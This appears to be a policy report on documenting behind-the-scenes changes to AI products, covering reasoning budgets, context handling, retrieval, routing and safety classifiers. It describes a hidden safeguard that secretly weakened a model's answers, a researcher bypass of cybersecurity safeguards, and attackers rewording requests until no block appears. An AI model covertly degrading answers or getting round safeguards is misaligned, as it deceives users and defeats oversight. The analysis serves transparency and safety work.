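On difficult tasks, the amount of reasoning a model writes before it answers can greatly affect how well it does. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs AI benchmarks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. With the foundation's standard test software, Astra scored 54.8% at high effort and 38.6% at medium, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's report. Anthropic's change to Claude Code was also from high to medium effort, though for different models and work.

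In September 2025, OpenAI let paying ChatGPT users choose how long GPT-5 should think and changed the default for Plus subscribers from "Extended" to the shorter "Standard" setting. In the release notes, reproduced in devicebase's *Voice Updates* (2025), OpenAI presented this as more control for users and mentioned the old default only in brackets. According to BGR's *GPT-5's Thinking Speed Update Lets You Decide How Long ChatGPT Should Reason*, a choice made on the website initially had no effect in the mobile app, so the same person could get different amounts of reasoning in each.

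Both companies announced their changes, so these cases don't show that providers often cut compute in secret. They do show that an ordinary announcement can be a poor record. A researcher who wants to know in June why two sets of results differ would find a permanent, dated entry more useful than a dialog that appeared on screen in March.

The case for listing default reasoning budgets and any caps on them is strong, because the provider chooses these values deliberately, can describe them in a few words and knows that most users will keep the defaults. The case is weaker for variation within one setting, because a model may write far more reasoning for one question than for another even when nobody has changed anything.

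### Context handling

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. To keep a long conversation within this limit, a product can drop the oldest messages or use *compaction*, which replaces earlier parts with a summary. Its developers must also choose whether the model sees its own earlier reasoning. These choices don't change the weights, but they can have a larger effect than the compute budget.

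ARC-AGI-3 gives the clearest measurements. To run the test, ARC Prize needs a *harness*, the software that sends each game state to the model, carries out its moves and manages what it remembers. Its Standard harness is the same for every provider and lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize ran Astra with both and published the score and total cost at each level of effort:

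| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, but they come from different effort levels. The gap is about 36 percentage points when both use maximum effort and 45 when both use high effort. Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. Moving from high to medium effort lowered its score by 16 points with the Standard harness and only 1.5 with the adapter. The effect of a compute change can therefore depend heavily on how the system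 handles context, so a log that recorded only compute budgets could mislead readers.

OpenAI had already run a similar experiment on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI explains in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output. OpenAI had an interest in showing that the benchmark understated its model, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra are consistent with its result.

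The official harness and the Claude Code bug both stopped the model from seeing most of its earlier reasoning, though the harness was designed to do so. The effect is probably larger on ARC-AGI-3 than in most everyday use, because the model has to learn the rules of these games over many moves, which makes memory unusually valuable. Someone who asks a chatbot a single question would see little or no difference.

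OpenAI found that Codex performed worse the more often it compacted a single session, and that a growing share of sessions used compaction. OpenAI changed the feature to avoid summarizing summaries, and added a warning that long conversations could make the model less accurate. Even where compaction works much better than dropping old messages, it can still give worse results than a conversation short enough not to need it.

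The ARC-AGI-3 results caused confusion because people reported scores without saying how the model's context was handled. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. OpenAI had not hidden anything, because the adapter behind the 99.9% score uses documented features that any API customer can turn on.

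Context handling should be its own item on the list, alongside system prompts and compute budgets. A provider could easily decide that changes to it fall outside inference-compute budgets. Keeping less text does save computation, but Anthropic's bug and ARC Prize's tests both involve what the model can remember. The practical problem is deciding which changes to include. During its Codex investigation, OpenAI reviewed more than 100 code changes to the software that passes requests to the model, and most such changes probably don't affect what the model reads. Rules for keeping old messages, retaining reasoning and triggering compaction are a more manageable set.

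### Retrieval

When ChatGPT searches the web, it rewrites the user's question as one or more search queries, collects pages and cites some of them in its answer. OpenAI can change the number of queries, the sites they target, the supplier of the results or the choice of pages to cite. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) compared four ChatGPT settings, from version 5.2 to 5.5, and found that retrieval differed between them. It also found that OpenAI's developer API only partly reproduced ChatGPT's searches, so testing through the API is a poor substitute for observing ChatGPT directly.

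The best-documented possible change is a fall in ChatGPT's use of Reddit in August 2026. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reported figures from Promptwatch, which tracks the sources chatbots cite. Reddit's share of citations in ChatGPT's search answers fell from an average of 3.83% between 18 July and 7 August to 0.52% between 14 and 17 August. Reddit's citations fell much less in two Google products over the same period, by 11% in AI Overviews and 31% in AI Mode.

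Promptwatch had also noticed that the share of ChatGPT's search queries containing "site:", an operator that limits a search to one website, rose from 0.37% to 16.8% in a day on 8 August. A chatbot that goes directly to chosen websites might well find fewer Reddit threads. But Search Engine Journal's *Why Reddit's ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn't Fully Explained* points out that Reddit's share fell in two steps, from nearly 4% to about 2.5% on 8 August and then to below 1% on 14 August. The new queries could explain the first, smaller drop more easily than the second. Promptwatch also could not rule out a fault in its own data collection.

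Other companies that track chatbot searches disagree about what happened on 8 August. Searchable's *ChatGPT's research depth doubled* (2026) found a similar rise in "site:" queries. It also found that the number of pages ChatGPT showed it had consulted per answer rose from 11.6 to 22.5, but Searchable was unsure whether ChatGPT was doing more research or only displaying more of it. Dejan (2026) saw no change on that date in a separate collection of 196,692 queries, and found the "site:" operator in only 0.14% of August's queries. Dejan suspects that ChatGPT's use of the operator depends on the type of prompt. If so, the change may have affected only certain kinds of question.

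Two days before the queries changed, OpenAI published a notice saying that an update to GPT-5.6 Sol would make the model more reliable with facts and its answers more focused. Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT search now uses the site:operator at scale*, called the notice "somewhat vague" and linked it to the new search behaviour. He also looked in the system prompt for an instruction to avoid Reddit and did not find one. The notice did not mention search, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had changed the model, the search tool or both. OpenAI could have answered that question with one line about retrieval in a component log.

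Promptwatch's *ChatGPT Citation Drop After GPT-5.3* (2026) shows that the average number of sources per ChatGPT answer fell around 4 March 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3. It also fell for the other ChatGPT models that Promptwatch tracked. This suggests a change in the search system the models share, since a new model would not by itself change how the others behave.

A change in retrieval can also start outside the provider. *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) reports that Reddit's share of ChatGPT citations fell from roughly 10% to 2% in September 2025. At about the same time, Google stopped letting automated tools request 100 search results at once. If OpenAI was buying search data from companies that relied on Google, this may have cut off the lower-ranked results where Reddit threads often appear. The marketing data company Semrush doubted that this could explain the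 whole fall. If Google's change was the cause, OpenAI might have modified nothing, in which case Abraham and Bucknall's component trigger would not have fired.

A chatbot's answers can also become outdated without any change to its search settings, because its sources may stop being updated. Klonick and DiResta report that Grokipedia, xAI's AI-generated encyclopedia, appeared not to have updated any articles since 24 April 2026. They cite an estimate that AI systems had linked to it about 356,000 times.

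Chatbots' citation patterns change constantly. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) divided 90 days of data into two-week windows and measured how consistently chatbots favoured certain pages over others on the same website. For ChatGPT, windows two weeks apart shared 40% of that variation, and windows ten weeks apart shared only 14%. The total number of citations may be steadier. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that the number of search results varied considerably as chatbots evolved, while citation behaviour changed less. Neither study gives a direct baseline for one website's share of all citations, but given their findings, a sudden fall after three stable weeks is more informative than a gradual decline.

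The case for listing retrieval changes is fairly strong, although the evidence about causes is weak. A provider can reduce the influence of Reddit, one of the largest collections of human discussion on the internet, and users have almost no way to find out. Evidence that such changes make answers less accurate is missing, because the Reddit figures only measure citations. A workable rule would cover the provider's own decisions, such as switching search suppliers or excluding a website, and a supplier's changes once the provider learns of them. It would exclude daily changes in search results, because listing them would produce many entries that tell readers very little.

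### Tool access

A new tool changes what a model can do and often how it approaches a task. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For one maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added combat rules and a model of how the patrols moved. ARC Prize attributes results from this harness to the model and its tools together, and notes that its human testers had no such tools. It describes the programs Astra built but gives no score for PRO-LONG, so this example shows a change of method but not how much it helped.

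Documented changes to tools in live products are less dramatic. Codex edits files with a tool called apply_patch, which OpenAI improved in version 0.45 of the Codex client, the program that runs on the user's computer. In a 2025 investigation, OpenAI found that the new version performed as well as earlier ones on several evaluations and used about 10% fewer tokens. It also found reports of the model deleting a file and recreating it when apply_patch failed, which could lose work if something interrupted the model between the two steps.

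A user later traced a different Codex fault to the software around the tools. *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (johnzfitch, 2026) attributes the fault to a security measure that ran whenever the client started. The first affected version came out on 1 October 2025, a month before OpenAI published an investigation that found no single large cause for the complaints. The user reported the problem with benchmarks on 8 January 2026, and the account lists a fix the next day. This is one person's account of their own discovery, though it links to the public code changes. The security measure did not add or remove a tool, so a log of only the tools the model could use would not have shown it.

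Users also change which tools are available. OpenAI noticed that people were connecting more outside tools to Codex over time, and it recommended simpler set-ups based on its evaluations. A customer who sees worse results may therefore have caused them by adding tools. A reliable log from the provider would at least let them check whether the built-in tools had changed on the same date.

There is little evidence that providers have harmed users by changing tools without telling them, so the case for listing tool access depends more on what tools make possible. A model that can run code or open web pages can act on its mistakes, and the EU's Code of Practice already treats additional tools as a possible reason to update a risk assessment. Adding or removing a tool, or changing its permissions, is also a clear event that a provider can easily record. Changes to a tool's internal code are much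 more common, and the apply_patch example suggests that many would interest users mainly because of cost.

### Tokenizers

Tokenizers are the weakest candidate for a separate entry because a provider can rarely change one without also changing the model's weights. A tokenizer gives every token a number, and the weights contain a separate row of values for each number. Suppose token 4,812 stands for "bank". Training adjusts row 4,812 to reflect how people use that word. If the provider then installed a tokenizer in which 4,812 stood for "purple", the model would treat every "purple" as if it were "bank". The provider would have to retrain at least part of the model to fix this, which would change its weights. A rule that covers new and modified weights would then apply, so the tokenizer wouldn't need its own entry.

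The software that produces or selects tokens can still cause problems. A word can often be split in more than one way. If a model's training data almost always split "unlock" into "un" and "lock", the model may handle the word badly when a bug splits it into "unl" and "ock".

There seems to be no well-documented case of a provider changing an existing model's tokenizer. The nearest is a bug that OpenAI found in Codex's *constrained sampling*, a method that limits which tokens the model can choose so that its output follows a required format. The tokenizer had not changed, but the bug produced token sequences unlike those the model had learned from. Some answers switched language mid-sentence, in one example from English to Korean. OpenAI estimated that the bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions.

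OpenAI also compared the exact tokens that reached the model across several months of API software versions. It found that one version had added two line breaks around the description of the available tools, and concluded that they did not affect performance. A provider that keeps older versions of its software can therefore check for accidental changes in how it encodes text.

Providers could report a new tokenizer in one line of the entry for each new model. The main reason to report it is that it can change what customers pay for the same text. If the seventh item on the list should be a component that providers can change independently, sampling fits better than the tokenizer. Anthropic already tells customers that it can change its sampling logic without changing the weights, and the Codex bug shows that a sampling fault can visibly damage an answer.

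## Components that decide whether a request is answered and by which model

A safety classifier can stop the model a user chose from answering, and a routing policy can send the request to a different model. A badly worded prompt or missing history can make an answer worse, but the chosen model still writes it. Providers often change classifiers and routing policies, and what users can find out about a change varies even between products from the same company.

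### How a threshold trades one error for another

A classifier blocks requests whose risk score is above a threshold that the provider sets. At any threshold, it will block some harmless requests (*false positives*) and let through some harmful ones (*missed misuse*). Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases missed misuse.

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones a day. With the threshold at 0.5, its classifier blocks 2% of the harmless requests and misses 5% of the harmful ones. If the provider raises the threshold to 0.7, the classifier blocks only 0.5% of the harmless requests but misses 20% of the harmful ones. The last row of the table shows the result if the provider instead trains a better classifier, which blocks fewer harmless requests and misses no more harmful ones.

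| Classifier | Harmful requests missed per day | Harmless requests blocked per day | All requests blocked per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5 | 5 | 20,000 | 20,095 |
| Threshold of 0.7 | 20 | 5,000 | 5,080 |
| Retrained classifier | 5 | 5,000 | 5,095 |

Nearly all the blocked requests in this example are harmless because harmful requests are so rare. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier correctly allows 98% of harmless requests, but only 95 of the 20,095 requests it blocks are harmful, or about 1 in 212.

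Raising the threshold to 0.7 unblocks 15,000 harmless requests a day and lets through 15 more harmful ones, or 1,000 harmless requests for each harmful one. The change is worthwhile only if missing one harmful request does less damage than wrongly blocking 1,000 harmless ones. A provider might accept this ratio for spam and reject it for biological weapons.

If a provider falls back to a weaker model instead of refusing, and the weaker model's answer is only a fifth as bad for the user as a refusal, then 15,000 false positives do as much harm as 3,000 refusals. The break-even ratio drops from 1,000 to 200, so a provider that offers a fallback has more reason to keep a strict threshold.

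Users can at best observe the last column of the table, which falls by about 75% whether the provider raises the threshold or retrains the classifier. The provider could truthfully announce "75% fewer blocked requests" in either case, but raising the threshold also quadruples missed misuse. Even the provider can't count the misses directly. At a threshold of 0.5, they are 5 of the 980,005 requests that pass, and a random sample of 10,000 passing requests would probably contain none. The provider has to estimate the miss rate from a test set of requests it already knows to be harmful.

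### Fable 5's visible fallbacks

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 together with Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, both have the same weights, and Fable 5 has additional safeguards. The two names therefore refer to different deployments of the same model.

At launch, flagged cybersecurity and biology requests went to Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. In its launch post, Anthropic said it had tuned these classifiers cautiously and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

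Rates for different kinds of work vary widely around that average. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, Anthropic found that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safeguard, after which Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. A score measured with the classifiers off is therefore for a different configuration from the one most customers use.

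Fable 5's score is also lower than a weighted average of the other two models' scores. If 79.1% of attempts had matched Mythos 5's average and the remaining 20.9% had matched Opus 4.8's, the score would have been about 86.9%. The tasks that trigger the classifiers may be unusually hard, or switching models partway through a task may itself lower performance. Chance could also explain part of the gap, since each benchmark run involves only a few hundred attempts.

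Anthropic both tightened and loosened the classifiers over the following two months. The first change followed a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. After the US government learned of the report, it imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published when the government lifted the controls on 30 June, describes a new cybersecurity classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming.

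Anthropic says it deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin". A small classifier failure then usually lets through one of these requests instead of a dangerous one. Anthropic puts the Amazon finding within this margin because several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. The margin for Fable 5 was much wider than for any earlier launch.

The second change, in August, relaxed the biology classifier. At launch it had blocked almost every biology question, including ones about lab results and symptoms. Anthropic rewrote the rules for what it should catch, consulted experts and retrained it on new data. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in Anthropic's tests. Requests in fields such as virology and toxicology would still go to another model, which by then was Opus 5.

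Each announcement gives figures for only one side of the tradeoff between blocking harmful requests and flagging harmless ones. For the cybersecurity classifier, Anthropic quantified how well it blocked a known technique but not how many more harmless requests it flagged. For the biology classifier, Anthropic quantified the drop in fallbacks but said only that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. The biology update probably resembles the retrained classifier in the table more than a raised threshold, given how much Anthropic says it rebuilt, though the 85% figure alone is compatible with either.

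### One name, several models

Routing lets a provider serve several models under one product name, so the product can change even when none of the models do. Suppose a router sends 70% of questions to a fast model that gets 60% of them right, and 30% to a slower model that gets 90% right. The product then gets 69% right overall. If the provider saves money by sending 80% of questions to the fast model, and accuracy on each route stays the same, the overall figure drops to 66%.

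GPT-5's router worked roughly like this at launch, and because OpenAI continued to train it, the share of requests sent to each model could change without anyone deciding to change it. Abraham and Bucknall point out that OpenAI's system card reports safety results for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking" but doesn't specify which dated snapshot produced them, while the API offers a dated snapshot, gpt-5-2025-08-07. None of the seven surveyed companies with both a chatbot and an API discloses which snapshot is behind the chatbot at a given time. To identify what had written an answer, a ChatGPT user would have needed to know both which model the router chose and which snapshot of that model was running.

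OpenAI later used routing as a safeguard in Codex. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as having high cybersecurity capability. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors check for suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic, but warned that legitimate security work, and occasionally work unrelated to security, could trigger the monitors.

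OpenAI began rerouting requests before it notified users. At first, only the latest alpha version of Codex's command-line program showed a notice when another model had answered, and OpenAI promised to add the notice to its other clients within days. The checks applied mainly to whole accounts, although OpenAI planned to apply most of them to individual requests instead. Affected users could verify their identity to regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex.

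A forum post, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), describes an apparent example. On 12 February, a Codex user noticed that the product was slower and felt different than it had that morning. The user turned on detailed logging and found that the response listed gpt-5.2-2025-12-11 as the model. This is one person's unverified account, and the user only suspected that the cyber safeguard was responsible. The account is consistent with OpenAI's explanation that API request logs show the responding model, but most people would have had no reason to check those logs.

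OpenAI says its safeguards against this kind of suspicious activity are different in the API than in Codex. Its *Cybersecurity checks* tells developers that suspicious activity above certain thresholds can lead to an error message and a temporary loss of access to the model. If a business hasn't given OpenAI a separate identifier for each of its users, one user's activity may cause the whole business to lose access. If the business has provided identifiers, OpenAI can restrict just that user, after human review and warnings.

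OpenAI warns that, for approved cybersecurity customers, the model an alias points to can change and depends on each customer's approved access. Two companies could therefore send requests to the same model name on the same day and get different models. A public log could state the rule that determines which model a customer gets, but a developer would also need to know how that rule applied to their own account.

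Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 also vary by product. The apps fall back automatically, but API customers have to opt in. If they do, the response records the fallback. Abraham and Bucknall write that no provider in their sample discloses route assignment in API responses. That claim is too broad because it doesn't hold for safety fallbacks at Anthropic and OpenAI, though it may well hold for other kinds of routing. In either case, customers have to trust the provider's label.

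### The safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 had four new safeguards. Three covered cybersecurity, biology and *distillation* (using a model's answers to train a competing one). The fourth secretly weakened the model's answers about building frontier language models, including work such as designing the systems that spread training across thousands of chips. Anthropic was concerned about speeding up other companies that might build dangerous models without comparable protections. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but it wanted a safeguard that would also work against people willing to break them.

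Anthropic's original system card gave three examples of how the safeguard could weaken an answer. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds openly released models, reproduced them in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. The safeguard could modify the prompt or use *steering vectors*, which are numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. It could also use *parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, which trains a small number of weights and leaves most of the model unchanged.

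Abraham and Bucknall's component trigger would cover a modified prompt but not fine-tuned weights, and it is unclear whether it would cover steering vectors. Whether a developer had to log later adjustments to this safeguard could therefore depend on an engineering choice that makes no difference to the user.

In the original text, which the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Because the estimate covers all affected traffic, it includes any false positives.

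Anthropic disclosed all this in section 1.5 of a 319-page system card. The much shorter launch post described the other three safeguards but not this one. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to the passage. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that a backlash began within hours of the release. By the next day, Anthropic had decided to switch to the visible fallback it already used for cybersecurity and biology, and it revised the system card on 11 June.

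### The dispute over visibility

Lambert's main objection was that he could no longer trust the model in his own field. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying the user "categorically misaligned AI". If an engineer asks Fable 5 to speed up training code and gets a mediocre suggestion, the cause could be a hard task, an ordinary mistake by the model, or the safeguard weakening the answer. Engineers whose requests were outside the 0.03% of traffic that triggered the safeguard would have the same doubt, because they couldn't know that it hadn't been triggered.

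The method also had technical risks. Anthropic disclosed that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in the model, which led it to track measures of apparent distress. It found no increase in these measures with the version it launched. But a safeguard that deliberately degrades a model can also degrade it in unintended ways, and users who don't know about the safeguard can't report those effects as faults.

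Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI noted that Anthropic still allowed itself to use its best model for the same research. Goldman also quotes Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, who feared that the restriction would hinder AI work on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. A notice doesn't address any of these complaints. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the notice but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusal.

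Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", the phrase it had used in April about Claude Code's effort setting. It said it had hidden the safeguard because people can probe a visible one, and making a safeguard robust to probing takes time. It added that an invisible one can target requests more narrowly, so it could release the model quickly with very few false positives.

The argument about probing is sound but incomplete. An attacker who sees a notice knows immediately that an attempt has failed and can keep rewording the request until no notice appears. Without a notice, the attacker has to judge whether each answer is worse than it should be. The provider can make rewording harder by extending the classifier to cover more of the surrounding subject, but this also catches more innocent requests. Anthropic warned that users might experience more false positives while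 it refined the new version, but gave no figure.

But this argument is mainly about time. Anthropic had already chosen visible safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, where misuse could do at least as much damage. It had doubled the number of staff working on its safeguards in the month before launch and run more than 1,000 hours of outside testing on the cybersecurity classifiers. Making the safeguards for AI development visible too would have meant more work or a later release. The hidden version also lost part of its advantage when Anthropic described it publicly, because a competitor who read the system card could test Fable 5's code or compare its answers with those of Opus 4.8.

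The visible safeguard may well give more researchers a weaker answer than the hidden one did, but they will know which model wrote it and can use another product or report the error. That seems a good tradeoff for most users, especially since the hidden safeguard also gave them reason to doubt answers it had not affected.

### A document, a change log and a notice

The safeguard for AI development was public from the day Fable 5 launched, in a dated disclosure that named the model, so it wasn't a silent update under either of Abraham and Bucknall's definitions. It also wasn't an update, because Fable 5 had the safeguard from the start. Their component trigger would first have applied on about 11 June, when Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible one. Until then, a log that recorded only modifications would have contained nothing about the safeguard. To avoid this gap, the log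 would have to start with a list of the components in place at launch.

The case also shows why disclosures in a document, in a change log and at the moment of a request serve different purposes. An engineer who read the system card on 10 June could learn that the safeguard existed, but would need a notice with a particular answer to know whether the safeguard had affected it. A change log could help explain why the same test gave different results on Tuesday and Friday.

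| Event in 2026 | Document | Dated record of the change | Notice at the moment of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden safeguard at launch, 9 June | System card, but not the launch post | None, since nothing had changed yet | None |
| Visible replacement, 11 June | Revised system card | Changelog at the front of the card | Notice in the apps; reason for refusal in the API |
| Relaxed biology classifier, August | Anthropic's announcement | The same announcement, dated 7 August | Only for requests that still fall back |

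Documents also become outdated. According to the system card, Fable 5's fallbacks go to the most recent Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 at the time. Flagged cybersecurity requests kept going to Opus 4.8 after Opus 5 came out, so someone who relied on the card would expect the wrong model. Anthropic kept a changelog for the card, and the 11 June entry lists the sections changed because of the new safeguard. But the changelog records edits to the card, and the system can change without the card being edited.

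Notices appear only when a safeguard acts, so they don't tell users when one has been loosened. After Anthropic tightened the cybersecurity classifier, programmers could see the additional fallbacks. After it relaxed the biology classifier, people with everyday health questions got answers from Fable 5, with nothing on screen to indicate that Opus would have answered before. Anthropic announced that change. If a provider loosened a classifier without announcing it, users would see fewer notices and probably complain less, and the people most at risk from the extra misuse might not be customers.

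## Deciding which changes need an entry

Users may not notice when a provider loosens a classifier, so a rule for logging changes can't depend on complaints. Under Abraham and Bucknall's component trigger, the provider logs every change to a listed component. Under their capability and drift triggers, it logs only changes with a measured effect on the system's behaviour. A provider could also agree with a regulator in advance on classes of routine change, and write individual entries only for changes outside those classes.

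| Rule | Main cost | What it misses | How a provider could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log every change to a listed component | Many entries, most of them trivial | Changes to unlisted components, and changes that start outside the company | Bundle many edits into one vague entry, or make the change in an unlisted component |
| Log only changes with a measured effect | Hundreds or thousands of test runs per change | Small effects, and anything the tests don't cover | Run small tests, split a large change into small ones, or tune the system to the test set |
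| Log by class agreed in advance | Drafting and reviewing the classes | Harmful changes that fit a harmless-looking class | Write broad classes, or describe a change so that it fits one |

A provider can sometimes easily avoid an entry by changing a component that isn't on the list. For example, it can shorten answers by fine-tuning the model instead of editing the system prompt. The list should therefore include the weights, context handling and sampling as well as the components that Abraham and Bucknall name.

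Bundling is harder to prevent. Abraham and Bucknall suggest that future work could measure a *granularity gap*, the ratio of deployment changes to documented behavioural updates. A provider that made 200 changes in a quarter and documented 10 behavioural updates would have a ratio of 20 to 1. Outsiders rarely know how many changes a provider has made, so an auditor would probably need the company's internal records to calculate this ratio.

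### How many tests it takes to find an effect

Suppose a model completes 70% of a set of programming tasks, and an edit to its system prompt lowers this to 67%. Anthropic eventually traced a drop of roughly this size to the brevity line in Claude Code. Scores also vary by chance, so the provider has to run enough tasks to tell whether a drop is real.

A common standard is a 5% significance level with 80% power. If the edit has no effect, the test wrongly reports one 5% of the time. If the 3-point drop is real, the test detects it 80% of the time. When each version attempts its own random sample of tasks, the number needed per version is approximately:

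(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 3,750

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The second bracket is the random variation in the two scores. Because the formula divides by the square of the drop, smaller drops take many more tasks to detect. A drop from 70% to 69% would take about 33,000 tasks per version.

The provider can reduce these numbers by giving both versions the same tasks. Suppose both attempt 1,000 tasks and get the same result on 900. Of the other 100, the old version alone solves 65 and the new version alone solves 35. The measured drop is 3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 5 points. If each version had attempted a different 1,000 tasks, the interval would have run from a 1-point gain to a 7-point drop, which is too wide to show that anything had changed.

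How much this helps depends on how often the two versions' results differ. The provider needs about 870 tasks to meet the same standard if the results differ on 10% of tasks, and about 1,740 if they differ on 20%. Language models are partly random, so even an unchanged system will solve some tasks on one run and fail them on the next.

### A provider that makes 20 changes a week

With separate samples, a provider that makes 20 changes a week would have to run about 75,000 tasks a week, even if it reused each version's results as the baseline for the next. At $1 a task, one set of tests would cost $75,000 a week. Using the same tasks throughout could reduce the total to about 17,400 runs, but it would also give the provider more opportunity to tune the system to those tasks.

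The resulting log would still contain many errors. Suppose that in a typical week, 2 of the 20 changes raise or lower the success rate by 3 points and the other 18 have no effect on it. Over a year, the provider would make 1,040 changes, of which 104 matter. The tests would find about 83 of these and miss 21. They would also flag about 47 changes that had no effect, so more than a third of the entries would be false alarms. A component log would have 1,040 entries, but it would include all 104 changes that matter.

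An effect-based rule also rewards providers for weak testing. If a provider runs only 500 separate tasks per version, it has about a 17% chance of detecting a 3-point drop. If it misses the drop, it can truthfully report that it found no significant effect. Under a component rule, testing less doesn't reduce the number of entries, so the provider has no such reason to avoid finding problems.

A large provider can avoid the problem of small samples by giving a new version to some of its users and comparing millions of conversations, which is enough to detect differences of a fraction of a percentage point. But few live conversations come with a known correct answer, so the provider has to rely on signs such as whether users repeat the question. With so much data, nearly every change may also have a statistically detectable effect, and the provider would still have to decide which effects are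 large enough to log.

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) shows how visible errors can mislead. It simulates a credit-screening system in which a program proposed edits to the rules for flagging suspicious cases. Reviewers checked every flagged case but only 5% of cleared ones, so they saw all the false alarms and few of the missed cases. When the system accepted any edit that reduced visible errors, it accepted 309 harmful edits, many of which reduced false alarms simply by flagging fewer cases. A provider that judged a safety classifier by user complaints would have the same problem, because users rarely complain about misuse that the classifier misses.

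Akhtyamov also tried a stricter test that compared the old and new rules on the same fully labelled cases and rejected any edit that made more than 0.5% of previously correct decisions wrong. It accepted 144 of 7,449 proposed edits, and none of them increased errors on cases held back for checking. But in the hardest setting, random errors put the exactly correct edit over the 0.5% limit 24 times.

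The stricter test also depended on up-to-date answers. When the simulated law changed but the test cases kept their old labels, the test rejected all 8,490 proposed edits, including the correct one 470 times. A provider that deliberately starts answering more biology questions would have the same problem, because its old test set might count the intended answers as failures. Akhtyamov used a fixed rule with random errors in place of a language model, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about commercial chatbots. Hidden errors and outdated labels would probably cause at least as much trouble in a real product.

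This evidence favours logging changes by component and using their measured effects to decide what to do next. If the provider finds an effect weeks later, the original entry provides a date and a possible cause to investigate.

### Changes that can be compared line by line

Akhtyamov gives another reason to treat the deployment layer differently from the weights. Programmers can use a *diff* to see exactly which lines changed between two versions of a text file. A provider can therefore see what was edited in a prompt or tool definition, and undo it by restoring the previous version. Fine-tuning may slightly change billions of weights at once. A comparison would show that the weights had changed, but no one could tell from it that the model had become more willing to give medical advice.

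The argument is sound for system prompts, tool permissions, compute budgets and classifier thresholds. For example, "threshold raised from 0.5 to 0.7" is both a complete diff and a useful description. The argument doesn't apply to trained models or search indexes. Classifiers are often trained models, as are some routers, and retraining them changes their weights. A search index may change in millions of places a day. A line-by-line comparison would be meaningless for these components, so the entry has to describe what the provider did and include test results.

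A complete diff also isn't enough to reproduce the system's behaviour. Akhtyamov points out that the same instructions can produce different results if the provider changes the underlying model, the sampling settings drift or a tool returns different data. A business needs the provider's log as well as its own, because even a perfect history of its prompts may not explain a change in its product.

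### Plans approved in advance

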